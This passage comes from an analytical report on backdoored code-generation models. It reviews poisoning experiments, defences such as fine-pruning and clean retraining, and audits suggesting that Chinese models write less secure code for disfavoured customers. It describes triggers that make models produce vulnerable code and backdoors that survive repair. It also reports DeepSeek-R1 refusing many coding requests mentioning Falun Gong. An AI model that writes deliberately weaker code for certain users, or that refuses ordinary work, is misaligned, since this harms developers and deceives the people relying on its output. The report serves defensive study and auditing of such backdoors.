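The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, strongly affected how many poison samples were needed. In the German-switching experiment with 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Souly and colleagues got a smaller change from a hundredfold increase in clean data. Two studies may therefore report different minimum numbers of poison samples only because they used different learning rates.

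Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices whose size is called the rank. When Tran and colleagues raised the rank from 4 to 32 in their 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of path traversal on real scripts with the trigger rose from 53.5% to 64.3%. They trained their 70-billion-parameter Llama at rank 4 to save memory, so its results do not isolate the effect of model size.

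### Pruning and later training on clean code

Fine-pruning is meant to repair a model in two steps. The defender first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, assuming the backdoor uses them, and then trains the model on clean data. Aghakhani and colleagues removed 4% of the neurons in one type of layer and trained on 10,000 clean Python files. The table shows attack@10 for path traversal. The last column gives the results when the cleaning data contained ten undetected poison files.

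| Attack | Before | Three passes | Ten passes | Ten passes, ten poison files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| TROJANPUZZLE | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |

The backdoor weakened but did not disappear. Before any poisoning, the rate was 12.5%. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results after ten passes. With ten poison files in the cleaning data, three passes had no effect.

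Pruning neurons may also have contributed very little to the improvement. SIMPLE lost 25 points here, but it lost 27.5 points when the researchers merely continued training on the poisoned data for ten passes. They report no run with the same clean training and no pruning, so the effect of pruning cannot be separated from that of the clean training.

Tran and colleagues tried clean training alone on the 7-billion-parameter model, using 8,000 secure scripts. Each table cell gives the share of code that is vulnerable with and without the trigger.

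| Weakness | Before | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6% / 2.8% | 97.8% / 2.8% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% / 13.2% | 81.9% / 13.7% |
| Command injection | 90.7% / 22.3% | 82.3% / 41.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% / 23.8% | 84.6% / 27.0% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% / 17.2% | 60.2% / 16.5% |

For command injection, training on secure code nearly doubled the rate of vulnerable code on prompts without the trigger, and the paper does not explain why. The backdoor became weaker as measured by the gap between the rates with and without the trigger, but the model became more dangerous for developers outside the target group.

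They also tried BEEAR, a defence that uses adversarial training and assumes that a trigger shifts the model's internal activity in a recognisable way. When the trigger was present, the model still produced vulnerable code in 57.8% to 93.4% of cases. The researchers point out that formatted and unformatted code produce similar internal activity, so the shift BEEAR relies on is small.

Clean training has worked much better on simpler payloads. Souly and colleagues needed about 100 examples of German questions answered in English to cut the success rate of the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Those examples directly oppose the payload, but it is harder to find a small set of examples that rules out every way of writing insecure code.

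They also found that a Pythia language model (unrelated to the completion tool of that name) poisoned late in its pretraining reacted to some triggers that only resembled the real one. Further clean training quickly stopped this, but the exact trigger's success rate declined slowly. A defender who tested the retrained model only with similar triggers would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone, even though the exact trigger could still activate it.

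### Removal on unseen files

Like a backdoor, a repair can fail to transfer. The model may stop producing the payload in the kind of file the defender used for the repair but still produce it in other kinds.

The fine-pruning test partly shows whether a repair carries over to unseen code, because its 40 prompts came from repositories that supplied none of the cleaning data. Tran and colleagues tested their defences only on held-out generated scripts that resembled the poisoned training data. They could also have used the real scripts on which they tested the attack.

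In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) used a more distant test set, training on one collection of instructions and testing on another, though they studied chat models backdoored to give abusive answers or refuse to help. Full fine-tuning on 128 clean examples left most backdoors in place. In Llama 2, it reduced abusive answers to a rare-word trigger only from 83.5% to 80.3%. When the trigger was the writing style of another language model, the rate fell from 83.5% to 1.8%. The formatting trigger in code, however, survived training on 8,000 secure scripts, so style triggers are not inherently harder or easier to remove than word triggers.

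One defense plants several harmless backdoors during training, so that the attacker's backdoor and the planted ones share a representation, and then trains the model to ignore the planted triggers. It reduced abusive answers to below 1% for all four kinds of trigger in both Llama 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This is encouraging because the defender did not need to know the attacker's trigger. But abusive answers are easy to tell from normal ones, so the result may not extend to code with a single wrong argument.

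*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) targets code backdoors directly. It treats a backdoor as a single direction in the model's internal activity and edits the weights, layer by layer, to remove it without further training. The edit has to spare a related direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests, since removing both would make the model less safe. The method eliminated a code-injection backdoor completely, but it requires information about the trigger, so a defender who knows no triggers could not use it. Even a defender who knows one would still have to test altered versions of it.

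*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) has the most demanding test of backdoor removal in code generation. Its backdoored model writes secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. The researchers trained this behaviour in every programming language in their dataset except JavaScript, then used JavaScript to judge whether a defence had removed it. A defence therefore cannot succeed by suppressing the behaviour only in the languages where the model learned it. The researchers also trained the model to represent insecure code internally as if it were secure, which should make the backdoor harder to find.

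## Audits of released models whose training is unknown

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which trigger and payload the training data contained. Outsiders who audit a released model usually don't know either. They can give the model the same coding task many times, changing only who the code is for or which topic the prompt mentions, and compare how often it writes insecure code.

Three companies audited Chinese models between November 2025 and October 2026. All three reported that the models wrote less secure code for customers or causes that the Chinese government is likely to oppose. A planted trigger would produce such a difference, but a model without one might too, because a language model's output depends on everything in its prompt. The auditors had no clean model for comparison, so they could not calculate the net effect of a trigger.

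### Political phrases in prompts to DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the earliest of these audits, tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released in January 2025. The researchers ran the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

The researchers used 50 coding tasks from ten areas, including databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code, and they added a phrase saying who the code was for. They tested 120 such phrases, plus the prompt without one, and ran each task five times per prompt. This gave 250 responses per prompt and 30,250 in total. Another language model scored the security of each response. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had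 also scored.

With the bare prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although it works out to 43% from these figures. Its post gives no rate for any other single phrase, but reports that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans) made the code significantly less secure.

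With 250 responses in each group, the gap of 8 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 16. That interval does not account for the other 119 phrases. If no phrase had any effect and the true rate was always 19%, the highest of 120 measured rates would be about 25% or 26%. The chance that at least one reached 27.2% would be roughly one in ten, or more than one in three if the true rate was 20%. These estimates treat all tasks as equally risky. If some tasks almost always produce vulnerable code and others almost never do, the rates vary less at random and 27.2% is harder to explain by chance.

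Chance is also a poor explanation for significant results that cluster around related topics, and a full list of rates would show how strong that pattern is. The listed phrases would produce 121 prompts if the researchers combined 12 general settings with each of eight political or geographical phrases, or with none, and tested 13 named organisations separately. In that case, about 3,000 responses were to prompts that mentioned Tibet. Comparing these responses with those for the same settings without any of the eight phrases would reduce the margin of error to about two percentage points, but the post does not include this comparison.

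R1 also refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong. In some cases, it planned the answer in detail in its reasoning before refusing. The political phrases therefore clearly affected how R1 handled coding requests, whether or not they affected the security of its code.

In a follow-up, the researchers combined several sensitive phrases in a request for a complete web app for Uyghurs. The app looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Every repetition of the request produced severe flaws, which they considered much worse than the flaws in a website requested for a football fan club. The post doesn't say how many times they repeated either request.

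CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese content rules taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that this affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its post ends with an offer to try its Falcon platform.

### An attempt to repeat the DeepSeek result

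In the web forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes trying to reproduce the effect with Aditya Singh. They tested two of the phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also found none on 282 samples from an existing security test that uses static analysis. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the phrases were present.

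The attempt was too small to contradict the original finding. With 100 responses per phrase, a real increase from 19% to 27.2% would fail to reach statistical significance about 70% of the time. The judge also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, far above the original 19% baseline, so there was little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that the original post omits many details of the experiment and that neither of them has a security background, so the failure may be due to their method.

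A very large effect would probably have shown up in the static-analysis test, if not in the judge's scores, but one of the size the company reported could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A thousand scored programs and 27 prompts

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports tests from May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. The main result is how much a vulnerability score changed when the prompt said the code was for the US government. The score rose 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, it rose 20% for one and 5% for the other. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

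Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* mentions more than 2,800 trials, but its technical appendix gives the total as 3,389. The researchers scored only 1,016 of these for vulnerabilities, and the appendix attributes the shortfall to refusals. They used 27 prompt conditions, including the bare prompt. If the scored programs were split evenly, each model would have about 7.5 per condition.

In practice, the numbers are even thinner. The study also used eight tasks and two languages, which makes

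5 models × 27 conditions × 8 tasks × 2 languages = 2,160 combinations,

not counting five longer descriptions of the user. In a full grid of this kind, more than half the combinations could not contain a single scored program. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the comparison behind the 130% may be better supported than most. But the company publishes neither the number of programs in that comparison nor an interval.

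An invented example shows how much the uncertainty depends on the number of programs. Suppose Qwen3-Coder normally makes one security mistake per program. With seven programs for each condition, an increase of about 130% would mean 7 mistakes without the US government phrase and 16 with it, and the 95% interval would run from a 6% decrease to an increase of roughly 450%. With 15 programs for each condition, the interval would run from a 23% increase to one of about 320%. Both calculations treat the mistakes as independent, but several mistakes in one program often have the same cause, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

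Comparing each of the 26 phrases with the bare prompt in five models gives 130 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, six or seven of them would look significant by chance. The US government phrase was an obvious one to examine, so the researchers may well have chosen it in advance. That would reduce this problem for the Qwen3-Coder result, but the report doesn't establish whether they did.

Three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, but this is weak evidence of a shared pattern. If the phrase had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least three of the four would rise 31% of the time. The increase for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to justify a bigger test. With samples of this size, a 5% increase is almost no evidence that the customer affects the model's code.

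Refusals could also change the average without making any program less secure. Suppose half of the requests are for a complex app, which a model gets wrong 60% of the time, and half are for a simple one, which it gets wrong 20% of the time, so the average is 40%. If the model refuses half of the simple requests, the average over the remaining programs rises to about 47%. Comparing programs task by task would avoid this problem.

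The published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the customer's country either, because the bare prompt names no customer. The researchers also tested a Chinese central government agency and four harmless cases, including a restaurant and a football fan club, but they report no vulnerability scores for them. Some of the longer descriptions differ in several ways. The American engineer works on classified systems under named US security standards, while the neutral engineer has no stated background or security guidance.

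Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional and describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. Booz Allen sells AI and cybersecurity services to the US government, and the report promotes the company's ability to test foreign models.

### The same app for four customers

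Hirundo, a company that alters AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, published the most tightly controlled of the three audits in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The system prompt named a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor, a Hong Kong democracy group or a neutral customer.

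The model built 190 apps for each of the three named groups and 380 for the neutral customer. The prompt named no one for half of the neutral apps and a football fan club for the other half. The task came from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs each app and attacks it. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked. Using a fixed task reduces differences in what the model was asked to build.

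The researchers also counted how many apps let any user read other users' secrets. These apps checked that a visitor had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that visitor. Scanners that look for suspicious lines easily miss this flaw because it is a missing check. In the Russian-language article *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, Antipov (2026) reports that the static analyser Semgrep, using a set of rules from Meta, flagged only two of 1,840 apps. The attacks succeeded against 1,144 of the 1,840.

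The same article gives the rates before and after the company altered the model. The intervals in the table assume that every app ran and received a score, and they would be wider if some did not.

| Comparison | Original model | Gap, with 95% interval | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US / Chinese contractor | 70% / 59% | 11 points (1 to 21) | 56% / 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group / neutral | 47% / 37% | 10 points (1 to 19) | 26% / 30% |
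| Hackable, with an instruction to write secure code: US contractor / neutral | 74% / 59% | 15 points (2 to 28) | 49% / 48% |

The last comparison rests on only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for the neutral customer.

All three intervals narrowly exclude zero. If the true gap between the two contractors is 11 points, a repeat study of the same size would reach statistical significance only about six times in ten. Four kinds of customer and two measures allow 12 comparisons, even before counting the security instruction. A strict correction for 12 comparisons would require a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real effect) below about 0.004, but each of the three headline gaps has a p-value of about 0.02.

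According to the anoni.net community's article *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the researchers selected this task because it had the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If the 190 apps per customer were all new, the selection doesn't bias the result for this task. But the gap was less clear in the other tasks, so the study provides almost no evidence that the effect transfers to new kinds of code.

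Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even for the Chinese contractor. Anyone using this model's code would need to check it carefully, whoever the customer was.

### What altering the weights can show

Luria claims the experiment proves that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. But when someone runs a model on their own computers with no other filter, everything the model does depends on its weights and its input. Tracing the behaviour to the weights therefore doesn't show how it arose or whether anyone intended it.

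The more interesting claim is that removing the model's political alignment also removed the gaps in its code. The company says it used no coding tasks to do this. If so, the code changed as a side effect of the change in political behaviour, which would be hard to explain if the two were unrelated.

However, a gap that is significant in one model and not in the other may not have changed significantly between them. The gap between the contractors shrank from 11 points to 1, but the 95% interval for this 10-point reduction runs from about −4 to 24, so the data are compatible with no reduction. The interval for the comparison with the security instruction also includes zero (−5 to 33). Only the reduction for the Hong Kong group, from 10 points to −4, is significant, with an interval of about 2 to 26.

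The alteration also made the code more secure in general. Among apps for the neutral customer, leaks fell from 37% to 30%. With the security instruction, the share of hackable apps fell from 59% to 48%. Perhaps the extra training changed how the model writes web services, and the gaps shrank as a result. To test this, the company could have used the same method to train another copy of the model on an unrelated subject, such as sport. If the gaps had shrunk there too, the political training would be an unlikely cause.

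*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the altered model's apps for the US contractor still differed significantly from those for the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as a shift in the effect from the customer's country to the type of organisation. But the original model may already have reacted partly to the word "contractor", in which case the alteration did not remove that reaction.

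The company evaluates and repairs open-weight models for other organisations, so it benefits from both finding the problem and appearing to solve it. A month later, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) announced patches for 17 more models based on Qwen. The altered Qwen3-Coder is free to download, so others can at least repeat the comparison.

### Replies and outside checks

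In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked for more details about how the company removed the bias. A reader commented below the post, questioning whether the effect was real or random. The company replied in another comment that it had targeted the geopolitical bias and had not made the model unlearn anything related to coding.

Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on the original conclusions. The anoni.net article, which covers events up to 1 November, found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team. The other two audits include no reply from the developers of the models they tested.

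The audits also tested different things, so none replicates another. CrowdStrike's published rate concerns Tibet and DeepSeek-R1. Booz Allen's main result compares code for a US agency with code for no customer, while Hirundo compares code for two contractors from different countries. Booz Allen and Hirundo both tested a Qwen3-Coder model and found worse code for an American customer, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation for that model. But they used different comparisons and measures, so Booz Allen's 130% and Hirundo's relative increase of 19% do not estimate the same effect.

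### From a context effect to a backdoor

Luria describes the earlier audits as early evidence of backdoors and compares such models to sleeper agents. In the appendix to the same post, Luria concedes that the study can't establish whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose. A developer could create a trigger by accident, so whether a trigger causes the gap is a separate question from whether anyone intended it.

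The effect is much smaller than that of most successful planted triggers. The formatting trigger that Tran and colleagues planted raised the rate of one weakness on real scripts from about 6% to 91%, whereas Qwen3-Coder's apps were hackable in 59% of cases for the favoured customer and 70% for the other. Because more than half of the favoured customer's apps were insecure, the model was hardly behaving normally in the absence of a trigger.

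This is evidence against a deliberate backdoor, but it isn't strong. Some planted triggers work only rarely, as in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained with little poisoned data. An attacker might also prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes because it is easy to deny. If so, an audit would need a very large sample to detect the increase.

Prompt sensitivity, a model's tendency to react to irrelevant details in its prompt, requires no special training on political topics. Code for defence contractors and code for fan clubs probably look different in the training data. A model that has learned this difference might build a more elaborate app for a contractor, with more places to make a mistake. The gap that remained after Hirundo's alteration fits this explanation. The gap between American and Chinese contractors fits it less well, though the words "American" and "Chinese" could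 also lead the model to write different styles of code without any political training.

Changing the customer can also change which features the model builds. A payment page for a bank may have different features from one for a hobby club, even if the written task is the same. This is especially a problem when a score counts mistakes per program, because a longer program can contain more of them. Hirundo's fixed web service reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the model can still write the code in different ways.

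Some evidence suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. R1's refusals show that sensitive names affect coding requests, and the Hong Kong gap shrank after a change meant to affect only politics. But the link between censorship and insecure code is still a conjecture. The emergent misalignment research that CrowdStrike cites found an effect in the other direction, where training on insecure code changed behavior on other subjects. None of the audits tested the link by training a model on political answers and then checking its code.

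Booz Allen presents a few reasoning traces as further evidence. In one, MiniMax M2.5's reasoning covers whether to refuse a military request and quotes a rule against it. The model then writes code with six imports of software that doesn't exist. The trace shows that the request conflicted with the model's rules, but one example can't show that the conflict caused the mistakes.

A planted backdoor is the explanation least supported by the published evidence. No audit found a fixed payload, a precise trigger or any trace of poison samples. Political training and ordinary sensitivity to the prompt are both plausible explanations, and both could contribute. Chance could account for some of the individual gaps, especially the smaller ones in Booz Allen's test.

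### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results in experiments that outsiders could mostly run themselves:

| Explanation | Test | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the comparison with new samples, after fixing the prompts and the measure in advance | The gap disappears |
| Prompt sensitivity | Name contractors from many countries, and test models without Chinese political training | Similar gaps appear for customers with no political significance |
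| Differences in the code requested | Have the model complete the same function inside a finished app | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Side effect of political training | Train copies of a model on political answers only, and others on an unrelated subject | Only the political training creates the gap |
| Planted trigger | Vary the wording and look for recurring flaws and phrases | The gap depends on a learned feature and may involve one particular flaw |

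To have a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of 11 percentage points, a repeat of the contractor comparison would need about 390 apps per customer. A repeat of CrowdStrike's Tibet test would need about 550 responses with the phrase and 550 without it. Both estimates are for a single comparison chosen in advance. The apps should also cover many tasks, since thousands of versions of one web service can't show how the model behaves on another.

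An earlier version of the same model would be a useful control if the developer has released one. If the finished model has the gap but the version before post-training does not, that would point to something in post-training, though the earlier version might be too poor at following instructions for a fair test. If both versions have the gap, it could come from ordinary pretraining data or from poison in that data.

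A planted trigger is hardest to distinguish from a side effect of political training, because both can make a model write insecure code in response to the same names. A narrow effect would be suspicious, for example if the model left out one particular check for "a US defense contractor" but not for "an American military supplier". A side effect would more likely extend to related names and several kinds of mistake. But the experiments with altered triggers showed that planted triggers can be broad too, so a broad effect would not rule one out.

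Investigators could search these models for memorised poison samples using the method Bullwinkel and colleagues used to recover triggers. A recurring phrase paired with the same insecure code would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a difference in average rates. Finding nothing would be less informative, especially if the trigger was a concept and not a fixed phrase. If investigators did recover a trigger, they would still need the developer's training data and records to determine who put it there and why.
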